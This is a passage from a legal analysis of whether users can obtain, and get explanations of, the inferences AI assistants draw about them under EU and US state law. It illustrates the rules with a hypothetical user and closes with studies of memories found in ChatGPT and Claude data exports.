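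The first view starts from the broad meaning of "processing". Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large technology companies, defines it in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) as doing something with personal data, such as consulting, using or storing them. The GDPR sets no minimum duration for processing. In *Bridges* (2019), a British case about police facial recognition, the High Court held that the police had processed the personal data of passers-by who were not on a watchlist, even though the system scanned their faces and discarded their biometric data almost immediately.

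Excluding unrecorded inferences from the right of access would also give providers a reason not to record them. The Court addressed a related problem in *Rijkeboer* (2009). The city of Rotterdam had kept a man's data for much longer than a year, but after one year it deleted its records of who had received them. The Court held that the right of access necessarily extends to the past, and that such a short limit did not strike a fair balance unless the city could show that keeping the records longer would be an excessive burden.

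The opposing view relies on the wording of Article 15(3), which gives a right to a copy of data undergoing processing. By the time Ruth's request arrives, the activations are usually gone, and the EDPB's guidelines do not require a controller to supply data it no longer has. Recital 64 of the GDPR adds that a controller should not retain personal data only to respond to possible requests. *Rijkeboer* also differs because the city had created a record and then deleted it, whereas a run-time belief may never have been recorded in a form that a person could read.

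Privacy is also a reason not to create a record of an inference. If a provider ran a probe on Ruth's chat to answer her request, it would hold a new piece of sensitive information, which it could lose in a breach or use for something else. The GDPR requires controllers to keep no more data than they need, and a duty to record every inference would work against that requirement.

The case for treating the activations as personal data is strongest if the provider itself reads the trait from them. A provider might run a probe for age during every chat and use the result to select safety rules without saving it. That is profiling in the ordinary sense, even if it lasts less than a second. If nobody looks for the trait, it is less clear that a pattern spread over thousands of numbers is "information relating to" Ruth. Providers sometimes cache parts of a computation for minutes or hours to avoid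 repeating it. If a request arrived during that time, it would be harder to argue that there is nothing to copy, though the numbers would still be hard to interpret.

None of the Court's judgments discussed here concerned an inference that existed only during a computation. The second view is stronger for the right to a copy, because Article 15 as currently worded applies to existing data and does not mention reconstructing past data. The first view is stronger for the GDPR's other rules. A provider needs a lawful basis for processing personal data even if the processing lasts only a moment, and health data require a stronger justification.

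The data from which an inference is drawn can also have special protection. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the Court held that a partner's name could count as sensitive data because it could indirectly reveal an official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, Ruth's email about sick leave may be health data even if the provider never records that she is ill. An access request would give her the email but not the conclusion that she is ill.

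A model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, may themselves contain personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the EDPB rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. For a model to be anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract information about the people in the training data, directly or through ordinary questions. Regulators have to decide this model by model. A few months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority had argued that a language model does not store personal data and that people's rights apply instead to a system's inputs and outputs.

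That debate has little to do with the hostels. If a provider trained a model on Ruth's old chats, something about her might remain in its parameters. But the model inferred her budget from the message she had just typed, and could have done so without having seen her data before.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that access alone would not protect people from bad inferences. They read *YS* and *Nowak* as giving inferences only "economy class" protection, because the EU Court of Justice did not see data protection law as a way to check whether an assessment is sound. A person could learn that a company considers them a poor credit risk and still have no effective way to dispute its reasoning.

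They proposed a new right for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or could damage a reputation, are difficult to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before using such an inference, a controller would have to justify three things:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

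People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable. A lender that wanted to infer Ruth's income from the times of day she chats would have to defend the method publicly. Unlike with an access request, she would not first need to discover that the lender had made the inference.

Not all scholars accept that the existing law leaves such a large gap. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) argue in *Opinions Can Be Incorrect (In Our Opinion)!* that the GDPR's accuracy requirement already applies to opinions about people. If they are right, Ruth could challenge at least some bad inferences under the present rules. Purtova (2018) warns in *The Law of Everything* that if nearly all information relates to somebody in some way, data protection law applies almost everywhere and becomes too demanding to comply with or enforce. Bringing every inference within the law would make that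 problem worse.

The proposal also suits a lender's system for scoring applicants better than it suits a general-purpose assistant. The lender chooses what to predict and can explain why, whereas an assistant may infer dozens of traits in one conversation without anyone having decided that it should. The assistant's provider could justify a designed feature such as age prediction in advance, but it could hardly list every inference that a user's message might prompt.

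### Requests that a provider can refuse

Even a user entitled to an inference can lose the right to an answer if her request is abusive. The Court most recently ruled on this in *Brillen Rottler* on 19 March 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court Defines Limits to the GDPR Right of Access*, an Austrian man subscribed to an optician's newsletter and asked for his data two weeks later. The optician refused, arguing that he was known for making such requests to claim damages.

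The Court held that even a first request can be excessive. The person's intention matters more than the number of requests, and the controller must prove that it was abusive. HSF Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive* lists the time between providing the data and requesting access to them as a relevant circumstance. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU* notes that a controller can also cite public reports that the person has made a series of similar requests and then claimed damages.

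datenschutz notizen's *When Access Requests Become Abusive* expects few controllers to meet this standard, and Ruth has little to fear from it. She has used the assistant for her own purposes and wants to check what it holds. A researcher who opens 50 accounts, chats for a week and then sends 50 access requests would look more like the man with the newsletter, although she would be testing how the provider handles data and not seeking compensation. The ruling also gives providers a reason to be careful about refusing. According to E+H's *Access, Abuse, Damages*, the Court confirmed that a breach of the right of access can itself lead to a claim for damages.

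### The Digital Omnibus in December 2026

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would add a broader rule on abuse to the GDPR. It would amend Article 12, which sets out how controllers must handle requests, to give controllers what Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* calls flexibility on abusive requests. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft, contains the Commission's reasoning and the member states' changes to it. The Commission described abuse as people using the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". It also wanted to lower controllers' burden of proof and considered "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" excessive.

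That last phrase could hinder anyone trying to discover inferred traits. Ruth cannot ask for a specific label if she does not know it exists, so she has to ask for everything the provider has concluded about her. The reference to other purposes could affect people who request access for reasons besides privacy. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that a study by the European Trade Union Institute found the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work. In *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus*, the European consumer organisation BEUC asks lawmakers to reject the restrictions on access altogether.

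The member states' draft moved closer to *Brillen Rottler*. It treats a request as excessive if the controller can demonstrate an abusive intention. Its examples of abuse include asking for data solely to obtain compensation and offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. Under the draft, repeated requests are not automatically excessive.

The member states also kept the existing definition of personal data. This matters for access because, as EDRi's *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) explains, the definition determines when any of the GDPR's safeguards apply. The Commission's version resembled the approach in *EDPS v SRB*, but the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, considered it narrower than the case law, according to Addleshaw Goddard. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal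 eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that they also thought a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

The member states proposed rules on pseudonymisation (replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes) instead of a new definition. According to the explanatory text in the June draft, data that seem impersonal can become personal when they reach someone who has the means to identify the person. This would apply to both the organisation sending the data and the one receiving them. A provider that sent a coded "low income" label to an advertiser able to recognise Ruth could not avoid the GDPR by arguing that the label was coded.

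The proposal is still some way from becoming law. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Parliament was due to settle its position in February 2027, and noyb's *Ranking* counted more than 1,000 amendments tabled by its members to the parts on the GDPR and online tracking. In early December, the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the talks in Parliament had paused after a split within the largest political group, so Parliament may miss the February date.

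### California and Connecticut

Some American states address inferences more directly than the GDPR does. The California Consumer Privacy Act defines an inference as information, data, assumptions or conclusions derived from facts, evidence or another source. It counts inferences as personal information when they are drawn from other types of information on its list to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, characteristics, behaviour, attitudes, abilities and similar traits.

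In March 2022 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, published an opinion concluding that consumers can obtain inferences a business has generated internally, if the inferences meet two conditions. An inference must be drawn from a kind of information listed in the law, and it must be drawn to create a profile of the consumer. It does not matter whether the business made the inference itself or bought it, or whether the underlying information was public. Bonta pointed out that the law covers information collected "about" a consumer, which is broader than information collected from her.

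The second test excludes inferences that a business does not use to build a profile. The opinion gives the example of a business that works out a customer's full nine-digit postcode in order to deliver something. The same may apply to an assistant that infers from "I don't get paid until Friday" that Ruth wants a cheap room, uses the inference for one reply and keeps nothing. If it saves "has money problems" to tailor later answers, it has begun to build a profile. California's wording therefore suggests fairly clearly that providers need not disclose run-time beliefs that an assistant doesn't keep, which is unfavourable to users.

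Under the opinion, a business can withhold the algorithm that produces its inferences as a trade secret, but it usually has to disclose the inferences themselves. If it claims that an inference is itself a trade secret, it has to prove this, and a general statement that the information is proprietary is not enough. The opinion is advisory, but courts normally give such opinions weight.

A California amendment that took effect in January 2025 states that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. A provider therefore cannot argue that a trait falls outside the law simply because it is part of a model or a list of numbers. Ruth would still have to show that the numbers contain an inference about her and that the provider drew it for a profile.

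Connecticut added inferences to its right of access in a 2025 law that took effect on 1 July 2026. Consumers can ask whether a controller is processing their personal data and obtain those data, including any inferences about them the controller has derived from the data. They can also ask whether the controller is using their data for profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

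Connecticut's wording does not require the controller to have drawn the inference to build a profile, so a note that a provider made for one task and forgot to delete could be easier to obtain there than in California. The law does not require a controller to reveal a trade secret. It also does not settle the dispute over unrecorded inferences, because it grants access to data and does not explain how a controller could give access to an inference it never stored.

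### Ruth's request under the three laws

The table shows how these rules apply to the traits an assistant might infer about Ruth, assuming that her request is genuine and that no trade secret or other person's rights prevent disclosure.

| Where the inference is | EU | California | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memory: "Ruth has money problems" | Yes, in the stored wording | Yes, if saved to personalise later answers | Yes |
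| Chat-history summary that describes her as often ill | Yes, including any fuller version kept for the model | Yes | Yes |
| Segment label "low income", with a confidence score | Yes, both the label and the score | Yes for the label, probably for the score | Yes for the label, probably for the score |
| Stored working note: "she seems short of money" | Yes for the remark about her, less clearly for general reasoning | Only if the provider drew the inference for a profile | Probably |
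| Embedding of her activity, linked to her account | Probably, but in what form is unsettled | Unclear, although the format alone does not exclude it | Unclear |
| "Low income" label sent to an advertiser under a code | Yes from the provider; from the advertiser only if it can identify her | Yes from the provider | Yes from the provider |
| Run-time belief behind the hostel suggestions, with no record | Probably no right to a copy | Probably not | Probably not |

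## When a provider must explain how profiling works

If a provider sends Ruth a copy of her "low income" label, she learns what it concluded about her but not how it reached or used that conclusion. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR covers some of this. It lets people ask whether a controller makes automated decisions about them, including by profiling, and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for them.

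This right is much narrower than the right to a copy, because it is tied to the decisions described in Article 22. Such a decision must rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Controllers owe the information "at least in those cases", so a user could argue that the duty sometimes goes further. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) has not had to decide that in its main judgments on the subject.

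Article 22 also prohibits these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the controller relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. She can hardly contest it without knowing the reasons for it.

### When a score is itself a decision

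Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*, began when a woman in Germany was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit information agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors it had used or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

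If the CJEU had accepted that last argument, nobody could have given her a proper explanation. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain because it had not made a decision, and the lender would generally not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The CJEU avoided this by treating the score itself as a decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" if the applicant's score was too low.

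The outcome therefore depends on a factual finding about how banks use the scores, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site. The same score might fall outside Article 22 if lenders treated it as one item among many. Someone seeking an explanation may then have to prove how a lender uses scores, which she cannot observe. If she succeeds, however, both the agency and the lender have to comply with Article 22, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

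### The €10 phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned how much an explanation must contain. The customer who could not get the phone contract, called CK in the judgment, took her case to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its credit assessment. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from adding to what it had already told her, including that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

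In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the GDPR, and the decision became final. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing it, nevertheless concluded that the company had done enough, although it had provided nothing more since the ruling. CK challenged the council in Vienna's Administrative Court. That court appointed an expert, who drew up a list of the minimum information the company owed her:

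- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the company had given her for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in a certain age range gets the same number of points.

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after her own, which would have let her check whether the company's account was accurate. The Vienna court thought this check necessary because the favourable score the company had sent her did not appear to match the assessment behind the refusal.

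The CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, but it did not adopt the expert's list. It based this right partly on translations of Article 15(1)(h), since the Czech and Polish words for "logic" can mean "procedure" and "principles". It also reasoned that people need to understand a decision before they can contest it.

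The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula alone does not meet this standard, nor does a detailed description of every step. CK had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used, and the system's complexity did not excuse the company from explaining it. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must understand how the company used the data. The press release is not binding, but a list of data that omits their role in the result would hardly explain the procedure.

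According to the CJEU, the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. If the court confirmed that there were two conflicting assessments, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain why the one behind the refusal differed from the one it had sent CK.

### What a changed result can explain

Suppose a phone company gives every applicant 50 points to start. It adds 4 points for each year at the current address, subtracts 15 for each unpaid debt and refuses anyone with fewer than 50. Ruth has lived at her address for two years, and the company has wrongly recorded the previous tenant's debt under her name. Her score is 50 + 8 − 15 = 43, so the company refuses her.

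Without the debt, she would have had 58 points and got the contract. She would also have got it after two more years at the same address, with 50 + 16 − 15 = 51 points. Only the explanation about the debt would alert her to the mistake. A company that mentioned only her address would probably break the rule in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because she would not learn that it had used data about a debt. But she could not easily discover the omission.

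A similar method could work for a language model, which has no short formula to disclose. A lender could run Ruth's application through the model many times with the debt and many times without it, then report how often the model recommended refusal in each case. This would be better evidence than an explanation generated by the model, which can cite a plausible reason that had no effect on the answer. The CJEU requires the controller to explain the principles it *actually* applied.

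### Trade secrets

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A scoring formula could easily qualify. The CJEU held that if a controller claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

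An Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a law, because a member state cannot decide in advance how the right of access weighs against the protection of those secrets.

This procedure could help Ruth if OpenAI mistook her for a teenager. OpenAI might object that publishing the weights in its age predictor would help competitors, or help teenagers pass as adults. An authority could examine the weights in confidence and allow OpenAI to tell Ruth only that her evening use and the homework questions counted most.

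This remedy is slow, though. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the Austrian court had found in CK's favour. Arthur Cox (2025), an Irish law firm, advises companies to prepare a simple explanation so that they don't have to disclose technical information. Most people may get an answer sooner that way, but nobody outside the company will have checked it.

### Which assistant decisions would qualify

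Neither judgment concerned an AI assistant. The Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in *SCHUFA*, and assistants usually act without a person approving each step, so most disputes about them would be about whether the decision's effect is significant. Under the Article 29 Working Party's final 2018 guidelines on profiling, that depends on whether the decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination.

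A hotel suggestion would rarely meet this test. If the assistant recommends three hostels because it infers that Ruth is poor, she can ask for something better or look elsewhere. The argument for a significant effect is stronger if the assistant shows her only cheap rooms and connecting flights for years, because this could narrow her choices without her noticing, especially if she lets it make the bookings. Even then, she would have to show that she had lost access to something that mattered, not just that she had seen less suitable suggestions.

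The Working Party did not expect most targeted ads to have a significant effect either. It made an exception that could apply to Ruth, for people in financial difficulty who regularly see ads for high-interest loans and may borrow more as a result. An advertiser could reasonably argue that she is free to ignore a single ad, particularly one for a debt advice service. That argument is weaker if a system repeatedly shows her ads for expensive loans because it has inferred that she is desperate for money.

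It is harder to determine whether an age label counts as an automated decision with significant effects. If ChatGPT wrongly moves Ruth to its version for teenagers, she keeps her account and most of its functions, and she may be able to correct the mistake by verifying her age. But the label blocks material that adults may lawfully use, and she may have to show her face or passport to a company she doesn't know. If verification is unavailable, the restriction could last for months. The GDPR's preamble also states that automated decisions with significant effects should not concern a child, so classifying the label as one would call into question a measure meant to protect children. The case for an explanation is strongest for an adult who cannot get the label removed.

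A suspension has a better chance of qualifying. The Working Party's guidelines list cancelling a contract as a legal effect, so ending a paid subscription could fall under Article 22 even if the user can buy a similar service elsewhere. In 2023 Amsterdam's Court of Appeal ruled in favour of several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. Uber argued that its staff had been involved, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic. However, a driver who loses an account also loses income, while a provider could argue that a two-day suspension from a free chatbot is only an inconvenience. Ruth's position would be stronger if she used the assistant for work or lost access to documents stored in it. If a properly informed employee had reviewed her case and could have reversed the decision, Article 22 would not apply.

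### An assistant used by a lender or employer

The GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention as examples of significant decisions. If a bank lets an assistant read and reject Ruth's application, she is clearly entitled to an explanation. She may also be entitled to one if an employee makes the final decision but nearly always follows the assistant's recommendation. If the employee uses the assistant only to summarise the application and then personally reads the bank statements, the bank can argue that a human made the decision.

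An employer can make automated decisions about some applicants and not others. Suppose an assistant ranks 500 CVs and a manager reads only the top 20. The manager decides among those 20, but the ranking has already eliminated the other 480. This is an automated decision even if the employer always planned to interview only a few people, because the ranking determined which applicants were eliminated.

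*SCHUFA* does not necessarily extend this duty to the assistant's provider. SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business and was a controller, whereas a provider that handles CVs only on an employer's instructions is normally a *processor*, the GDPR's term for an organisation that processes data on a controller's behalf. The employer would then owe the explanation and would need enough information from the provider to give it. The provider would closely resemble SCHUFA if it used Ruth's own chats to create a "money problems" score and sold it to lenders who relied on it.

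### Notices that people should receive without asking

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require controllers to mention automated decisions in their privacy notices. Article 13 applies when the data is collected from the person, and Article 14 applies when it is obtained elsewhere. Both use the same wording as Article 15(1)(h), including the reference to Article 22, but the duties differ mainly in timing and detail. A lender's notice can describe its scoring to all applicants in advance, whereas its answer to Ruth's request must allow her to understand a decision it has already made about her.

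Ruth can also learn from a notice that an automated decision is possible, which she might not otherwise think to ask about. But a provider that considers its hotel suggestions insignificant can leave this information out of its notice for the same reason it would refuse her request.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would change Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission's version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the member states' apparent decision to drop that change. In May 2026, a revised draft from the Council of the EU (2026) restated the right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions. The draft also states that a controller may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. This could help a bank argue that an automated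 refusal is necessary for a contract, but it would not remove Ruth's right to an explanation.

### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions that fall outside Article 22 because a human took part. It applies when a *deployer*, the organisation using an AI system, bases a decision on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

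Article 86 covers only the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes many systems used in employment and, as the trade association Leaseurope notes, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. If a bank clerk rejected Ruth after reading an assistant's risk assessment, the article could therefore apply even if the clerk had thought carefully about the case. It generally would not apply to hotel suggestions, ordinary ads or age labels in a consumer chatbot. A bank that adapts a general-purpose assistant to judge borrowers can bring it within the high-risk rules, but an assistant is not high-risk merely because somebody could use it that way.

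The Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed part of it shortly before that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the general date did not change. Article 86 is separate from the chapter with the main high-risk obligations, so a user could argue that it is already in force. But it depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the rules for that classification do not yet apply to Annex III systems, so a lender would have a good argument for waiting until December 2027.

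People may also not know they have anything to ask about. Article 26(11) will require deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when they use such a system to make or help make decisions about them. The agreement Parliament and the member states reached in May 2026 set fixed application dates for this duty too, according to Digital Policy Alert.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, fully applicable since February 2024, has advertising rules that apply even without a significant effect on the user. Article 26 requires online platforms to show users on whose behalf each ad is shown, who paid for it, the main parameters that determined who would see it and, where possible, how to change those parameters. Article 27 requires platforms to describe in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their *recommender systems*, which select or rank content for users,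 and any options for changing them.

These duties could reach the hotel suggestions and ads that the GDPR's right to an explanation misses, but the information they require is less personal. A platform can satisfy Article 27 with a general statement that it considers location, price and past activity, without telling Ruth that it has labelled her "low income". Article 26 concerns the individual ad, but it covers only the "main parameters", so a platform can omit minor ones.

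It is uncertain how far Articles 26 and 27 apply to an assistant, because they cover only online platforms. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public at their request, which describes Instagram but not a private chat. An assistant that searches the web might instead count as a search engine, which neither article covers. Search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can be designated as very large, and must then offer a recommender option that does not use profiling and keep a public archive of ads. The archive would show the main parameters used to target a group, but not why Ruth belonged to it.

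The Act may be more useful to Ruth after a suspension. Article 17 requires a hosting service, which stores information its users provide, to give specific reasons when it suspends an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms. It must also disclose any use of automated means in the decision. An assistant that stores chats and files arguably qualifies as a hosting service. Ruth would not have to prove that the suspension significantly affected her, but the provider might identify the offending message without revealing a profile that had led the system to flag her.

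### California and Minnesota

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on those decisions. These rules cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare, and apply if the technology fully or substantially replaces a human decision-maker. An employee counts as involved in the decision only if she knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

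A business must give notice before it uses the technology in this way. If Ruth asks about a rejected loan, the business must explain why it used the technology, how the system processed her information to produce its output, and how the output affected the decision. The regulations do not count advertising as a significant decision, and an age label or a suspension from a chatbot would not normally fit any of the categories of significant decision. A business may also leave trade secrets out of its answer without first submitting them to a regulator or court, which *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires.

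Minnesota's privacy law, in force since 31 July 2025, gives consumers a right to question the result of profiling that contributes to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The law lists the decisions that qualify, including those about lending, housing, insurance, education, employment, healthcare and access to essential goods or services. The right applies even if the decision is not fully automated. Consumers can learn why the profiling led to the decision and review the data behind it. If feasible, the controller must also tell them what they could have done to get a different result and what they could do to get one in future.

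If the data were wrong, a consumer can have them corrected and the decision reconsidered. This would help Ruth if an insurer covered by the law had attributed the previous tenant's debts to her. The law generally applies to businesses that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers a year, or at least 25,000 if they earn more than a quarter of their revenue from selling personal data. It exempts banks and credit unions, and data about job applicants that an employer uses only for hiring, so many of the lenders and employers whose decisions matter most do not have to answer her requests.

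## What users receive when they request their data

Most people who want to see their data will press the download button in the assistant's settings rather than write a letter citing Article 15. They will receive a compressed folder of files. Hundreds of ChatGPT users have donated these folders to researchers, who have searched them for the notes ChatGPT wrote about its users.

### Memories in ChatGPT exports

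In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied exports from 80 of a group of 300 donors. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the organisers recruited the donors through the survey site Prolific and showed them how to get their data using the GDPR's right of access. Donors had to share their conversations but could withhold the other files. Twenty-seven of the 80 lived in the United States, so the exports probably came from the automatic tool available to any user rather than from staff handling individual legal requests.

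Dash and colleagues had to reconstruct the memories from the conversation files. ChatGPT's memory tool is called "bio", and the files record each time the model uses it. The researchers searched for replies from this tool containing the phrase "model set context updated". They followed a link from each reply back to the message in which ChatGPT had written the memory, and then to the user's message just before it. This produced 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 people, and the other 15 had none in their files.

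Ruth could search her own export in the same way. If she found "User has money problems" just after her letter to the debt collector, she would learn both what ChatGPT had concluded and what had prompted it. But the memories she found might not match the ones ChatGPT currently uses. A memory she had deleted could still be in the conversation file if she had kept the chat. If she had deleted the chat but not the memory, her search would miss it, although ChatGPT could still read it.

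Only 84 of the 2,050 memories (4%) followed a message in which the user seemed to ask for one. The researchers identified these requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". The search words listed in the paper are all English, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

To classify what the memories contained, Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and checked samples of its labels by hand:

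| GPT-4o's label | Share of memories | Agreement with the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 74%, averaged with the row below |
| Special-category data, such as health or religion | 7% | 74%, averaged with the row above |
| Psychological content | 52% | 93% |
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% | 94% |
| Logically inferred | 14% | 94% |
| Weakly supported | 5% | 94% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% | 94% |

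The 28% figure is much too low as a legal estimate of how many memories are personal data. GPT-4o received the GDPR's definition of personal data and the text of each memory, and it mostly picked out notes that contained a name or described someone's economic, social or cultural identity. The GDPR also covers notes that reveal little. "User prefers concise answers" relates to an identifiable person if OpenAI stores it under a user's login and uses it to shape her replies. Nearly all of the 2,050 memories would count as personal data. The 28% is closer to the share that would tell a stranger something personal about the user.

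The figure for psychological content could also mislead, because the researchers counted any memory that described a mental state, and 73% of those memories recorded a desire, such as a preference or a goal. Some of the others were far more intimate. One described a user who felt lonely despite having friends and family. Another recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of limited access to doctors and "financial constraints", which is close to what Ruth suspects ChatGPT has concluded about her.

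Health was the most common kind of special-category data, and 35% of users with memories had at least one note about health. For example, an Italian user's memory recorded rheumatoid arthritis. OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asked it to.

### How closely the memories followed the chats

GPT-4o also rated how well each memory followed from what the user had said. One user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT saved a memory that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. GPT-4o classed this as a logical inference. Another user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported.

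These ratings depend on how much information GPT-4o had. For the percentages in the table, it had the current conversation and ChatGPT's earlier memories of the same user. If ChatGPT had wrongly noted in March that Ruth was in debt, a note in April that she was still in debt would look well supported. When GPT-4o had only the message that triggered each memory, its average rating fell from 4.25 out of 5 to 3.4. But GPT-4o did not have access to users' uploaded files, so it may have classed some accurate notes as unsupported, such as a user's name that ChatGPT had probably taken from a file uploaded for a job application.

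Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of memories were "directly grounded" in what users said. This figure comes from a simpler test, which measures how many of a memory's words also appear in the user's history. A memory can reuse a user's words and still be wrong about her. For example, "Ruth owes money to a debt collector" would score well even if the debt belonged to the previous tenant.

The study shows that an export can contain inferred traits if ChatGPT saved them as memories during a chat. It cannot show what share of ChatGPT's inferences were saved this way. The conversation files did not show whether OpenAI also held a summary of the user, an age category or a list of advertising topics. OpenAI has since moved from separate memories towards a continually updated summary.

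In a larger but rougher analysis, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella found that explicit requests from users were even rarer. He extracted 12,112 memories from the exports of 766 people, and only 0.6% showed signs of such a request. He used GPT-5 to label the memories and describes the work as a first pass that needs more checking. About 65% of the memories contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. One of the others was a note in Portuguese about late mortgage payments and the threat of losing a home.

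Garimella also found identifying details about other people in 703 memories, belonging to more than a quarter of the users. These details included children's names, spouses' employers and doctors' recommendations. If ChatGPT had saved "User's sister Ruth is in debt" for Ruth's sister, the note would be in the sister's export but not in Ruth's.

### Exports from other assistants

ChatGPT users can request a download of their data in the settings or through OpenAI's Privacy Portal, and it can take up to seven days to arrive. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the download contains "your chat history and other relevant account data". It also includes a viewer that opens in a browser and explains the files. OpenAI does not say whether the "other relevant account data" includes the memory summary, the age category or the advertising topics.

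If an export seems incomplete, OpenAI advises users to search it for the conversations they need and, if any are missing, to tell OpenAI whether the data still appears in ChatGPT. Ruth could do this for a missing conversation she remembers, but not for a "low income" label she has never seen.

Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* lists conversations, account data, voice recordings and most saved monthly recaps as part of the export. The export leaves out uploaded files and the Personal Finance dashboard. If Ruth had uploaded the debt collector's letter, she would get the conversation about it but not the letter.

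Anthropic does not mention memory on that page, but at least some exports have contained it. Portable AI Memory's *Anthropic / Claude*, written for people who want to move their memories between assistants, describes a real export from February 2026 that included a file called memories.json. The file had one block of text about the user's conversations and separate entries for projects. At the time, Claude still summarised each user's chats once a day, so newer exports may look different.

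The Local Stack's *I Asked an AI Chatbot for My Data* describes one such file. After 38 conversations with Claude, its author received about 24 kilobytes of text on his job, his emotional state and his view of himself. One passage described him as being at "a significant life transition point". According to another, his probation period at work was his only chance to leave before Italy's rules on unemployment benefit trapped him. He wrote the post with an AI that had analysed his files, so some quotations may be inexact.

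The same author received 482 megabytes from ChatGPT, including 971 conversations and 448 voice recordings. He concluded that OpenAI hoards raw data while Anthropic analyses its users, but the exports do not establish that difference. ChatGPT's notes about him could have been scattered through the conversation files, where Dash and colleagues found theirs, and he might not have recognised them. Perplexity, an AI search service, made him email its privacy team and fill in a form before it sent him 438 search threads and a spreadsheet of user data. He does not mention any profile.

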